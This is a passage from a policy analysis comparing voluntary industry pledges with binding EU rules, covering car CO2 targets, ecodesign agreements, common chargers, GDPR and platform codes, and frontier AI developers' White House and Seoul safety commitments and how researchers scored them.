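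The European Commission's *Monitoring the CO2 emissions from new passenger cars in the EU* (2010) compares manufacturers' 2009 results with these targets. The companies had until 2015 to meet them in full.

| Manufacturer | Average weight | Emissions in 2009 | Target | Still to cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota | 1,277 kg | 131.7 g | 126 g | 6 g |
| Peugeot | 1,292 kg | 133.6 g | 126 g | 8 g |
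| Fiat | 1,134 kg | 130.1 g | 119 g | 11 g |
| Volkswagen | 1,396 kg | 150.7 g | 131 g | 20 g |
| Daimler | 1,487 kg | 166.8 g | 135 g | 32 g |

Daimler had four times as far to go as Peugeot, even after the allowance for weight. These figures don't show which companies had tried hardest since 1998, because they give only the final levels. But ten years of official reports had given only the collective average, so the public couldn't learn from them how the companies differed.

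A manufacturer that misses its target pays a penalty on every car it sells. Until 2018 the penalty was €5 for the first gram over the target, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each one after that. A company that sold a million cars and missed by 5 grams would have owed €235 per car, or €235 million. From 2019 every gram costs €95, so the same company would owe €475 million.

Manufacturers may also form a pool and meet their targets as a group. This keeps the main advantage of the 1998 agreement, which let companies make the cuts wherever they were cheapest. But one named member of the pool is liable for the penalty, so the others can't go unnoticed within the group average.

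#### A gentle start

Only 65 per cent of each manufacturer's cars counted towards the requirement in 2012, rising to 75 per cent in 2013, 80 per cent in 2014 and 100 per cent in 2015. According to the European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community's integrated approach* (2010), the market as a whole had already met the 2012 requirement in 2009.

Very clean cars counted more than once in a company's official average. In 2012, a car emitting less than 50 grams counted as 3.5 cars. If a company sold 99 cars at 135 grams and one electric car at zero, its true average would have been 133.7 grams, but its official average would have been 130.4. To encourage electric cars, legislators let the companies that sold them emit more from their other cars.

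Almost five years passed between the Commission's finding that the industry's voluntary commitments had failed and the first year with binding targets, and almost eight passed before the targets applied to every car. In 2008, during this delay, people in the EU bought about 14.3 million new cars, which on average emitted nearly 14 grams more CO2 per kilometre than the industry had promised. If each car ran for 200,000 kilometres, that year's cars alone would emit about 39 million tonnes more CO2 over their lifetimes than if the industry had kept its promise.

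Denmark's ready-made law would have removed the two years of drafting and negotiation after February 2007. Companies would still have needed some time to redesign their cars, although less if they had known since 1999 exactly what the law would require. But the intermediate check was too weak to have triggered the law in 2003.

### Did cars improve faster under the law?

In official EU-wide figures, average CO2 emissions from new cars fell by 1.9 grams per kilometre a year between 2000 and 2007. They then fell by 13 grams in two years, from 158.7 in 2007 to 145.7 in 2009, before any binding target applied. Between 2009 and 2015, they fell by about 4.4 grams a year, to 119.5 grams.

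The timing fits the idea that a law works before it takes effect if it is certain to come, but other events in those years may also have contributed. Transport & Environment's *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009) attributes the new fuel-saving models of 2008 to the coming regulation, record oil prices and new car taxes based on CO2. The recession began that autumn, and in 2009 several governments paid people to scrap old cars and buy new ones.

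The recession explains little of the 5-gram fall in 2008. Buyers hadn't yet switched to smaller cars in large numbers, and the average weight fell by only 6 kilograms. The recession explains more of the 8-gram fall in 2009, when the average weight fell by 36 kilograms. Under the regulation's formula, that weight loss corresponds to a reduction of 1.6 grams. Even if the true effect of weight were twice as large, it would account for less than half of the fall. Smaller engines would account for some of the rest.

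Nobody can separate the law's effect from those of oil prices and taxes in this way for 2008. The later years are better evidence, because emissions continued to fall after the scrappage schemes had ended and after oil prices collapsed in 2014. By the official figures, the law and the national taxes together roughly doubled the pace at which emissions fell, but those figures came from laboratory tests.

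### Emissions in the laboratory and on the road

Testers measured a car's official CO2 emissions on rollers while it followed a fixed pattern of speeds. In *From Laboratory to Road* (2016), the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, compared the results with fuel use on the road for about a million cars, using drivers' own records, company fuel cards and other sources. It estimated that real emissions exceeded the official figures by 9 per cent for cars sold in 2001 and by 42 per cent for those sold in 2015.

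| Cars sold in | Official average | Gap | Estimated average on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 169.7 g | 9% | 185 g |
| 2015 | 119.5 g | 42% | 170 g |

Official emissions fell by 50 grams over those 14 years, but emissions on the road fell by only about 15, so more than two thirds of the apparent improvement appeared only in laboratory tests.

Manufacturers could achieve much of this legally. They could test a car with a fully charged battery, specially prepared tyres and no optional equipment, in a warm room where the engine ran efficiently. The test also left out air conditioning, which had become standard in the meantime. (The Volkswagen scandal of 2015 was a different matter, in which the company used illegal software to hide nitrogen oxides from diesel engines.)

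A gap existed under the voluntary agreement too, but the binding law made it more valuable to exploit. For a company that sells a million cars and is well over its target, one gram less in the test saves €95 million, whether or not the cars burn less fuel. National taxes based on the same test also gave buyers a reason to care about the laboratory figure. The organisation's earlier work found that the gap grew particularly fast after 2007 and 2008, when several countries introduced such taxes and the EU prepared its regulation. Because the law and the taxes came at about the same time, the timing doesn't show how much each contributed.

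Lawmakers had anticipated the problem, and the 2009 regulation required the Commission to review the test by 2014 and adapt it to real driving. A more realistic test applied to new models from September 2017 and to all new cars a year later. Since 2021 new cars have also had to record their actual fuel use. The Commission published the first results in 2024. Petrol and diesel cars emitted about 20 per cent more than in the new test, and plug-in hybrids, which many owners rarely charge, emitted about three and a half times the official figure.

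The law improved on the voluntary promise less than it first appears. Hardening made the 130-gram target enforceable but left the emissions test unchanged. A better test in 2012 would probably have done more for the climate than a stricter target under the old test.

### Household devices: conditions for accepting a promise

EU ecodesign law sets minimum standards for products, at first mainly for their energy use. The Ecodesign Directive of 2009 (Directive 2009/125/EC) told the Commission to prefer an industry's own measures where they would reach the goal faster or more cheaply than binding rules. Unlike the car agreement, the directive stated in advance what a promise had to contain. Among its nine criteria were these:

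- Companies taking part must represent a large majority of the sector, and others must be able to join.
- The objectives must be measurable and start from a defined baseline, with interim targets if the agreement runs for a long time.
- A monitoring plan must give independent inspectors a clear role.
- The public must be able to follow the results.

The Commission's 2016 guidelines made the criteria more precise. Signatories should together account for at least 80 per cent of the units sold in the EU, and at least 90 per cent of each signatory's own products should comply. Unlike the car agreement, the second rule puts an obligation on each company.

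Binding rules were also easier to adopt if an agreement failed, because the directive had already given the Commission the power to set requirements for a product, with the involvement of experts from the member states. For cars, the Commission had needed a new act of the Parliament and the Council.

#### Three agreements

The Commission accepted agreements on complex set-top boxes (which decode pay television) in 2012, imaging equipment such as printers and copiers in 2013, and games consoles in 2015.

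The agreement on games consoles has been the easiest to run. Microsoft, Nintendo and Sony make nearly all the consoles on the market, so hardly any other company can free-ride, and an inspector has only a few models to test. The three companies accepted power limits for menus and for playing films, but not for playing games, when a powerful console uses the most electricity. The agreement therefore met the criteria for coverage and monitoring even though it left out the most important use of the product.

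The set-top box agreement has since lapsed. By then many viewers were watching television over the internet, so its end probably mattered less than it would have in 2012.

The printer agreement is the most instructive case. It had dealt largely with energy, but by 2020 the Commission cared more about waste, especially single-use ink and toner cartridges. In its Circular Economy Action Plan of March 2020, the Commission announced that it would regulate printers and cartridges unless the industry reached an ambitious voluntary agreement within six months.

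That is about as clear as a public trigger gets, though "ambitious" still left room for argument. It was also demanding, because many manufacturers sell printers cheaply and profit from the cartridges. A promise to make cartridges easier to refill could cost them far more than a promise to use less electricity.

The industry proposed a new agreement, but the Commission found it inadequate. The Commission announced its decision to regulate in its ecodesign working plan of March 2022, 18 months after the six-month period had ended. It had the legal power to regulate printers but no rule ready to apply, because it still had to commission technical work, consult the industry and write the requirements. A power to make rules shortens the political delay but leaves most of the technical delay.

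#### The rule since 2024

The Ecodesign for Sustainable Products Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2024/1781) replaced the directive in 2024 and extended ecodesign to many products that use no energy. It still permits self-regulation but puts the main conditions into the law itself. At least two companies must submit a self-regulation measure, and the signatories must account for at least 80 per cent of units sold. The measure must be expected to achieve results more quickly or at lower cost than a binding rule. The Commission keeps an official list of accepted measures. It can remove a measure that no longer meets the conditions and set binding requirements instead.

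This covers four of the five parts fairly well. The trigger remains weak because the regulation sets no deadline for the Commission to bring a binding rule into force after an agreement fails.

### Phone chargers

In 2009 mobile phones came with about thirty types of charger, and people who changed phones usually had to throw away a working one. That June, after the European Commission threatened to legislate, ten companies, including Apple, Nokia and Samsung, signed a memorandum of understanding. They agreed that new phones able to exchange data with a computer would work with a common charger based on the micro-USB connector. Four more companies joined later.

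Within a few years most new phones used micro-USB, and the number of charger types had fallen from thirty to three main ones. The industry would probably have moved towards USB to some extent anyway, because it was cheap and carried data. But few voluntary agreements have produced a change so visible to ordinary people.

The memorandum let a company keep its own socket if it offered an adapter. Apple did so, and introduced its Lightning connector in 2012. In 2018 about half of the phones sold in the EU came with a micro-USB charger, 29 per cent with the newer USB-C and 21 per cent with Lightning. The memorandum also left out tablets, cameras and headphones, and it didn't require shops to sell phones without a charger, so people kept accumulating chargers they didn't need.

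The memorandum expired at the end of 2012, and the companies extended it by letter until 2014. That year the Parliament and the Council gave the Commission the power to require common chargers, but the Commission continued to seek a voluntary solution. In 2018 the industry offered a new agreement that would still have let companies keep their own connectors on the phone, and the Commission considered it insufficient. The Parliament demanded binding rules in January 2020, and the Commission proposed them in September 2021.

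Directive (EU) 2022/2380 followed in November 2022. It has required a USB-C socket on new phones, tablets, cameras, headphones and several other devices since 28 December 2024, and on laptops since 28 April 2026. Buyers must also be able to get a device without a charger. The first of these requirements took effect fifteen and a half years after the memorandum and about ten years after its last extension ran out.

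Some of that wait was useful. If legislators had passed a law in 2009, it would have prescribed micro-USB, which is slower and easier to damage than USB-C, and engineers didn't publish the USB-C standard until 2014. Opponents of the directive made a similar argument about any successor to USB-C. Legislators responded by allowing the Commission to update the technical requirements without a new directive.

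The years after 2018 are much harder to justify, when USB-C was already spreading quickly and the industry had made clear that it would not agree on a single socket. Apple kept its own connector throughout the voluntary stage. It introduced its first iPhones with USB-C in September 2023, ten months after the directive and more than a year before the deadline.

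## Codes of conduct under the GDPR and the Digital Services Act

Car makers and phone makers made their promises in place of a law. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since May 2018, companies can write a code of conduct for a law they already have to obey, but few industries have done so. Online platforms first signed codes on disinformation and hate speech, which the European Commission later brought under the Digital Services Act. Twitter left the disinformation code shortly before the Act began to apply to the largest platforms, and other platforms dropped many of their commitments before the code came under the Act.

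### How a GDPR code comes into being

The GDPR governs how organisations handle personal data. Many of its duties are general. A company must take "appropriate" security measures, for example, but what is appropriate for a dental practice may not be for a data centre. A code can spell this out for one sector. Articles 40 and 41 of the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) set out the procedure:

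1. An association that represents companies in the sector drafts the code. It may cover, for instance, what companies tell their customers, how they secure data and how they protect children.
2. The association submits the draft to a national data protection authority, which approves it if it complies with the GDPR and offers sufficient safeguards. For a code that covers several countries, the authority must first obtain an opinion from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which all the national authorities sit.
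3. The authority accredits a monitoring body, which must demonstrate its expertise and independence. The body decides whether a company is fit to join, checks that members comply and handles complaints.
4. If a member breaks the code, the monitoring body must take appropriate action, which can include suspending or excluding the member. It tells the authority what it did and why.

The authority keeps all its powers. It can investigate and fine a member without waiting for the monitoring body, and it must withdraw the body's accreditation if the body no longer meets the conditions.

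The main difference from German youth media protection is that a GDPR code doesn't protect its members from action by the regulator. In the German system, the regulator can't act against a television channel that followed a defensible ruling by its industry body. A member of a GDPR code can cite its membership as evidence that it complies with the law, and an authority must take membership into account when deciding whether to impose a fine and how large to make it. But an authority can also treat a breach of the code as a sign of negligence.

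In its *Report on the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024), SRIW, a German association for self-regulation in the information industry, asked the Commission to clarify that membership always counts in a company's favour. The request suggests that companies could not already rely on this.

Even a reliable discount on fines would be worth little to most companies. By 2024 the authorities had imposed about 6,680 fines worth €4.2 billion. Ireland and Luxembourg accounted for €3.5 billion of this, mostly from a few very large technology companies, and the average fine elsewhere was roughly €100,000. If an ordinary company has a 1 per cent chance of such a fine each year, and membership reduces the expected fine by a fifth, it saves €200 a year, which won't pay for much monitoring.

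### Why there are so few codes

According to the European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024), the authorities had approved only two EU-wide codes, both for cloud services, and six national ones. Businesses told the Commission that codes had great potential as a cheap way of complying. They blamed the low number on slow approval, a lack of engagement by the authorities, and burdensome requirements, including setting up an accredited monitoring body.

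SCOPE Europe, a subsidiary of SRIW that monitors one of the cloud codes, gave more detail in *Call for Evidence by the European Commission on GDPR* (2024). Associations that want an EU-wide code may not know which national authority is responsible for it. Authorities miss the deadlines in the GDPR, apply different criteria to monitoring bodies and sometimes charge fees that could deter applicants. Competitors who draft a code together also have to worry about competition law. SCOPE Europe reported that several industries had shown interest in a code or begun drafting one, but that the procedure had often stopped them. It has a commercial interest in more codes, but its account largely matches what other businesses told the Commission.

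SRIW also wanted authorities to approve a code unless they could show that it conflicted with the GDPR. This would speed up approval, but a weak code would then give its members official evidence of good behaviour. For example, IAB Europe (2024), the online advertising industry's trade association, asked authorities to simplify drafting procedures and recognise its own Transparency & Consent Framework as an EU-wide code. Many websites use this framework to ask visitors for permission to track them. Two years earlier, the Belgian authority had fined the association €250,000 because it found that the framework broke the GDPR.

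The authorities say they have tried to help, and the EDPB (2023) pointed to its guidelines and a procedure for informal sessions on draft codes. It also reported that most authorities considered their resources insufficient. Staff numbers rose in all but two countries between 2020 and 2024, yet only five authorities thought they had enough people. All the authorities together receive more than 100,000 complaints a year. They must deal with every one, and people can challenge the result in court, so an understaffed authority will probably put complaints before an optional code.

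The Commission asked for clear timelines for approving codes. The EDPB's reply, *Statement 6/2024 on the Second Report on the Application* (2024), asked for more money and staff but did not address the timelines.

By August 2026 the register on the EDPB's *Codes of conduct* pages listed three EU-wide codes and at least 24 national ones, for groups as varied as Austrian insurance brokers, Polish hospitals and Danish parish councils. The Commission's 2024 report counted only six national codes, but the number hasn't quadrupled since then. At least eight of the national codes on the register rest on texts or decisions older than the report, so its count was probably too low. Even 24 is a small number for a law that covers almost every organisation in Europe and had applied for eight years.

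### The EU Cloud Code of Conduct

The three EU-wide codes are all for companies that handle data on behalf of other companies. Two are for cloud providers. The third, on which the EDPB gave its opinion in June 2024, is for firms that help run clinical trials (datenschutz notizen, *EDPB publishes opinion on the code of conduct for service providers*).

Cloud providers have a commercial reason to join a code that has little to do with fines. A business that stores customer records with a cloud provider remains responsible for them, and the GDPR allows it to use only providers that offer sufficient guarantees. Membership of an approved code helps a provider show that it offers them. A provider with 10,000 business customers can show them all the same verified declaration instead of answering 10,000 questionnaires. Shops and dentists gain much less because few of their customers would ask about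 a code.

The Belgian authority approved the EU Cloud Code of Conduct on 20 May 2021, according to JD Supra's *First EU-wide Codes of Conduct for Cloud services*. The work had started years earlier, when the Commission brought together an industry group to draft a cloud code. The data protection authorities reviewed that draft in 2015 and found it still had serious gaps.

A provider signs up particular services rather than its whole business. It declares that a service complies, and SCOPE Europe then collects information, examines some of the code's controls more closely and publishes a report. SCOPE Europe's *Verification of Declaration of Adherence* (2026) for the software company Salesforce follows these steps. The code has three levels of compliance, all of which require the provider to meet every rule. At the higher levels, independent certificates or audits must also support some or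 all of the provider's evidence.

The EU Cloud CoC announced that providers had declared more than 1,700 services by the code's fourth anniversary, and SCOPE Europe's *Celebrating Achievements and Collaboration in 2025* puts the total at more than 1,750 by the end of 2025. These figures are hard to interpret because one large provider can declare dozens of services, so the number of member companies is much lower. They also don't show how many services the monitoring body rejected or made providers improve, which would be a better test of the monitoring.

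It also does not show what the code changed. Large cloud providers held security certificates before 2021 because business customers demanded them, and these certificates count as evidence under the code. Some of the 1,750 services may have needed little more than new paperwork to join. Evaluators of the American Performance Track programme faced the same problem with factories that were clean before they joined.

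SCOPE Europe owns the code, runs its secretariat and monitors its members. The Belgian authority still accredited it, after checking for conflicts of interest as the GDPR requires. The rival cloud code, from the trade association CISPE, uses three outside inspection firms. CISPE therefore doesn't inspect companies against its own rules, but firms that compete for the same clients have some reason to be lenient.

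### The disinformation code

In April 2018 the Commission asked online platforms to write a code against disinformation and said it might propose regulation if the results were poor. Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and several advertising associations signed the code that autumn. Microsoft joined in 2019 and TikTok in 2020. The signatories promised to cut off advertising money for sites that spread disinformation, label political advertisements, act against fake accounts, help users find reliable information and support researchers.

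The Commission had set up a group of media organisations, fact-checkers and academics to advise on the draft code. Before anyone had signed it, the group complained that it contained no measurable objectives and did not even qualify as self-regulation.

The threat behind the code was also weaker than in the case of German hate speech. Most disinformation is legal, and a law requiring platforms to delete false but lawful statements would have met strong free-speech objections. The companies could reasonably assume that the Commission wouldn't propose one.

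The code had a built-in review. The companies reported monthly before the European elections of May 2019 and assessed themselves that autumn. The Commission was to evaluate the first twelve months, and it published its findings in September 2020. It found that platforms applied the code unevenly across services and countries and had no common definitions, and that the code left out some important tactics. The Commission also lacked good indicators of whether anything had improved. National media regulators had already found that they couldn't verify much of what the companies reported, because the companies gave them too little country-level data.

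The review led the Commission to propose the Digital Services Act in December 2020 and to publish detailed guidance in May 2021 on what a better code should contain. The proposed Act set general duties for platforms and provided for voluntary codes.

The companies agreed to much more the second time. In June 2022, 34 signatories, including fact-checkers and campaign groups, presented a code with 44 commitments and 128 measures. The largest platforms would report every six months, with figures for each country. Parliament and the governments had reached a political agreement on the Digital Services Act two months earlier, so the platforms knew a law was coming and roughly what it would require. The prospect of a credible law seems to have strengthened the commitments, although each signatory could still choose which ones to accept.

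Measurement improved too. In September 2023 the signatories published a pilot study in which an outside company, TrustLab, searched for disinformation on six platforms in Poland, Slovakia and Spain. It found the highest share on X (formerly Twitter), which had already left the code.

### What the signatories dropped

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. Early in 2023 the Commission publicly criticised the company's first report under the new code for lacking data. Twitter withdrew from the code in May 2023, and the responsible commissioner, Thierry Breton, replied on Twitter, "You can run but you can't hide." The Digital Services Act began to apply to the largest platforms three months after the withdrawal.

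Breton was right that Twitter was still bound by the law. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks their services pose, for instance to elections, and take reasonable measures against them. The Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover for failing to do so. Joining a code is voluntary and is one way to reduce a risk. But if a platform turns down the Commission's invitation to join without a proper explanation, the Commission may take that into account in deciding whether the platform has broken the law.

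In February 2025 the Commission and the board of national regulators recognised the disinformation code under the Digital Services Act, with effect from 1 July. Since then the largest platforms have had to pay independent auditors to check every year whether they keep the commitments they signed. The findings are published, so a platform can no longer quietly neglect a commitment.

Recognition therefore gave the companies a reason to commit to less. Democracy Reporting International, a research and campaign group, compared the measures the platforms signed up to in 2022 with those they submitted in January 2025 and found that they had dropped nearly a third. They cut fact-checking commitments most. Google told the Commission that it would not build fact-checks into its search results or YouTube videos and would drop all its fact-checking commitments before the code came under the act. Its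 head of global affairs, Kent Walker, wrote that building in fact-checks wasn't appropriate or effective for Google's services.

Users probably lost less than these figures suggest. Google had never used fact-checks to rank its search results, so it was withdrawing a promise it hadn't put into practice. The shorter list is arguably more honest. But hardening was meant to make the companies keep their 2022 promises, and they were free to remove the inconvenient ones first.

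### The hate-speech code

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube signed the EU's code on illegal hate speech in May 2016, five months after the German pledge. They made much the same promise, to review most valid reports within 24 hours and remove illegal content where necessary. Campaign groups and public bodies across the EU then tested the companies by sending them 600 reports in the first round and more than 4,000 in some later ones.

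| Results published | Reports reviewed within 24 hours | Reported content removed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 40% | 28% |
| May 2017 | 51% | 59% |
| January 2018 | 82% | 70% |
| February 2019 | 89% | 72% |
| June 2020 | 90% | 71% |
| October 2021 | 81% | 63% |
| November 2022 | 64% | 64% |

The platforms improved fastest in 2016 and 2017, while Germany was preparing and passing the NetzDG and the Commission was warning that it might legislate as well. They got slower again as the Digital Services Act approached. This fits the model of legislative threats, in which a promise loses its value to a company once the law is coming anyway. The timing doesn't prove that explanation, since the pandemic disrupted content moderation and the list of signatories changed from year to year. Musk's purchase of Twitter can't explain the last result, because the testers had finished months before.

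The Commission recognised a revised version of the hate speech code under the Digital Services Act in January 2025. The signatories now promise to review at least two thirds of reports within 24 hours, a smaller share than they reviewed in that time in each monitoring round from 2018 to 2021. The target covers only reports from the recognised organisations that carry out the monitoring, so a platform could meet it while neglecting reports from ordinary users, as Twitter neglected them in the German tests of 2017.

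### When leaving a code matters

X signed the revised hate-speech code less than two years after leaving the disinformation code. It probably treated the two differently because of what the law requires of platforms that haven't signed. The hate speech covered by the code is illegal, and the Digital Services Act obliges platforms to deal with reports of illegal content whether or not they have signed a code, so staying out would have relieved X of little. Disinformation is mostly legal, and no statute requires platforms to work with fact-checkers. Leaving that code therefore freed X from specific duties and left it with only the general duty to reduce risks.

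A company that leaves a GDPR code gains even less than X would have gained by refusing to sign the hate speech code. The GDPR code only explains duties the company already has, so when it leaves, the public loses some outside monitoring but no legal protection. The main weakness of the GDPR codes is that most companies never saw a reason to join, because the law came first and no promise could prevent or soften it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models also came after its statute.

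The commitments in the disinformation code predated the Digital Services Act and were far more detailed. Each time a platform dropped a commitment, the details of that commitment no longer applied to it. To restore them, the Commission has to show that the platform's own measures against a risk are inadequate, which takes time. It opened a formal investigation of X in December 2023, partly over the spread of manipulated information. Two years later it fined the company €120 million for misleading blue check marks, an inadequate register of advertisements and obstacles for researchers who wanted data. By then, more than two and a half years after X had left the code, the Commission had still not decided the part about manipulated information.

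Lawmakers could have made leaving harder. The Digital Services Act could have treated the June 2022 commitments as the normal standard for reducing risk and required any platform that dropped one to show that it had something equally good. Google could still have argued that fact-checks don't suit a search engine, but it would have had to produce evidence. However, companies that know they can't take back a promise will promise less, so the 2022 code might have had far fewer than 44 commitments.

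## What frontier AI developers promised and what they have delivered

Frontier AI developers made their first major promises to a government at the White House in July 2023. Those promises came with none of the regular reports or audits that the EU's disinformation code now involves. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the developers went further and agreed to write down when a model would be too dangerous to release. Researchers have since searched public documents for evidence that the companies kept their promises, but in many cases couldn't tell whether they had.

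### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies signed in July 2023, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Eight more followed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, describe eight commitments. In practice, a company agreed to:

- test its models by red-teaming, in which staff and outsiders try to get a model to do harm, for example by asking it for help with a biological weapon
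- protect its unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could copy to run the model) and reward outsiders who report security flaws
- share information about risks with governments and other companies, publish what its models can and can't do, and mark AI-generated audio and images
- study the risks of AI to society, and support its use on problems such as the early detection of cancer.

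The companies intended to keep these commitments until regulation covering the same issues came into force. This settled when the promises would end, but it was not review-triggered hardening, because nobody had agreed to propose a law if the companies did badly. The Biden administration said it would keep reminding them of their responsibilities and take "decisive action to keep Americans safe", but didn't specify the action. The next administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. The voluntary commitments remained in place, but the officials who had negotiated them had left.

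### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed in Seoul, and four more joined later. The text, of which a policy archive keeps a copy as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), obliges each company to:

1. publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025
2. set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it chose them, and monitor how close its models come
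3. describe the safeguards that will keep risks below the thresholds
4. "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards can do that
5. give public reasons if it changes its approach, and explain what part outsiders play, if any, in checking it.

Under this design, each company controls both the trigger and the consequence. It sets its own thresholds, tests its own models and promises to withhold any that fail. Governments may advise on the thresholds, but they have no agreed role when a company crosses one.

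| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | None, and much of the wording is general | Each company's own thresholds, which should be possible to check |
| Monitor | None | None |
| Review date | None | A deadline for publishing the framework, but no date for reviewing results |
| Consequence of failure | None | None from outside; the company must hold back a model it can't make safe enough |

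Publishing a framework is the only duty in either set of commitments that has a deadline and can be checked with a yes or no. METR, a research group that tests AI models, compared three such policies in August 2024 and twelve in the December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found that the number of companies with frameworks had more than doubled in 2025. The deadline probably helped, although the EU and California gave the largest developers another reason to publish that year.

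Twelve of the 20 signatories had therefore kept this promise by the end of 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung appear on neither list. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). They were about 16 months late, and the Seoul text attaches no consequence to missing the deadline. However, the companies with the most capable models, for which the pledge matters most, did publish frameworks.

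### What 30 yes-or-no questions could show

To test the White House commitments, Wang and colleagues turned them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the original text. One is whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, such as an employee who might steal the model weights. Two of the researchers independently scored all 16 companies on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions (76 per cent) and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. They accepted only evidence that the companies themselves had made public by the end of 2024.

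The average score was 53 or 54 per cent, depending on the version of the paper. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13 per cent. The average for securing model weights was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

#### Why a zero may mean silence

Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company that guarded its weights well but said nothing about it, because describing its defences might help a thief, would score zero, the same as a company that neglected them and said nothing. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, so they have little to guard.

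The need for secrecy doesn't justify all of the missing disclosures, though. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each documented two of the three security measures, and each measure was documented by at least one company. Wang and colleagues reasonably conclude that the other companies could disclose more without putting their weights at risk.

jugendschutz.net could test the hate-speech pledge from outside, but nobody outside OpenAI can find out in a similar way whether an employee could leave with the weights. For a promise like this, a monitor needs access to the company.

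#### Why a high score may not mean a change

Every company published what its models could do, but surely would have done so anyway to attract customers. Half of the companies made no audio or image models, so they met all four indicators on marking AI-generated content without doing anything. Those indicators made up 13 per cent of the maximum score.

The researchers also gave a company credit for constructive steps even when its other actions worked against them. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. This approach was a consistent way to score such a vague promise, but it means a company can earn a point for very little.

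A company could also score a point for something it was already doing when it made the promise. The automated part of the search covered company actions since the beginning of 2023, six months before the first companies signed and 18 months before Apple did.

The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent, and the next eight averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' ordinary business practices were closer to the commitments. A better test of the White House commitments would also score the same companies on their practices in June 2023 and compare the two sets of scores.

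### What the safety frameworks actually promise

While Wang and colleagues looked for compliance, Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit research organisation SaferAI scored the written frameworks of 12 companies. They used 65 weighted criteria, drawn mainly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company has defined how much risk it will accept, for example as a number of deaths.

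A framework scores 0 per cent on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100 per cent on one it fulfils to the highest standard. One researcher scored most of the criteria, a second scored those on governance, and two others then checked all the results for consistency. They published their reasoning for all 780 scores.

Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33. The median was 18, and Cohere came last with 8. These scores look low partly because the standard is very high. Nuclear operators have had decades to develop their procedures, while frontier AI developers have had only a few years.

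Stelling and colleagues therefore also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best provision that any of the 12 had written on each criterion. It would score 54 per cent, three times the median. This standard is fairer because a company can hardly call a provision impossible when a competitor has already published it. The gap was widest for governance, which includes audits and clear responsibility for decisions. The median governance score was 20 per cent, while the best existing provisions together would have earned 75 per cent.

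SaferAI had helped one of the companies, G42 of the United Arab Emirates, write its framework, which ranked third. The researchers disclose this help, and readers can check the scores against the quoted passages.

Stelling and colleagues concluded that the wording of these promises makes it difficult to determine whether a company has kept them, which is the most important finding for anyone reviewing them. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" a measure or would take it "as appropriate", even for a decision as serious as pausing development. They described risks as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Several judged their risks relative to those of competitors, which could let standards slip across the industry.

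A reviewer can't measure compliance with "as appropriate", though the companies had some reason to be vague. They were writing rules for abilities that no model had yet, and a very specific promise could have turned out useless.

A better-written framework wouldn't guarantee better conduct. xAI had promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests and limits. Stelling and colleagues scored only the text of the frameworks, so a company could earn a high score for a promise it later broke.

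### When companies acted on their thresholds

Some frameworks have had visible results. In 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI put stronger safeguards on new models because their own tests couldn't rule out that the models might help someone make a biological weapon. According to Bengio and colleagues, the companies reported measures including tighter security, controls on use and real-time monitoring. Capability thresholds are meant to work this way, with companies adding safeguards before a risk is confirmed.

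This evidence is limited, however, because the companies ran the tests and described the safeguards themselves. They also released the models, so these cases don't show whether they would keep the most demanding part of the Seoul pledge, which is to hold a model back.

Anthropic came closer to that in 2026 with Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help. The company restricted access to Mythos and in June publicly released Fable 5, a successor with safeguards. The promise may have contributed to this decision, but a company with such a model has other reasons to be careful, including the risk of lawsuits and government intervention. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered Fable 5 suspended within days of its release, citing national security.

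The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and published that February, calls the frameworks the most detailed form of voluntary risk management by AI developers but judges their effectiveness "uncertain". Outsiders have rarely assessed whether companies comply, partly because the frameworks are new, but also because companies publish little and there are no standard external audits. The report lists how far companies meet their voluntary commitments as one of the gaps in the evidence.

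More time will solve only the first of these problems. Anthropic's first framework was three years old by late 2026, but a longer record of what a company chooses to publish cannot replace an audit.

### Three scorecards, three different pictures

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, published its latest index in July 2026. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

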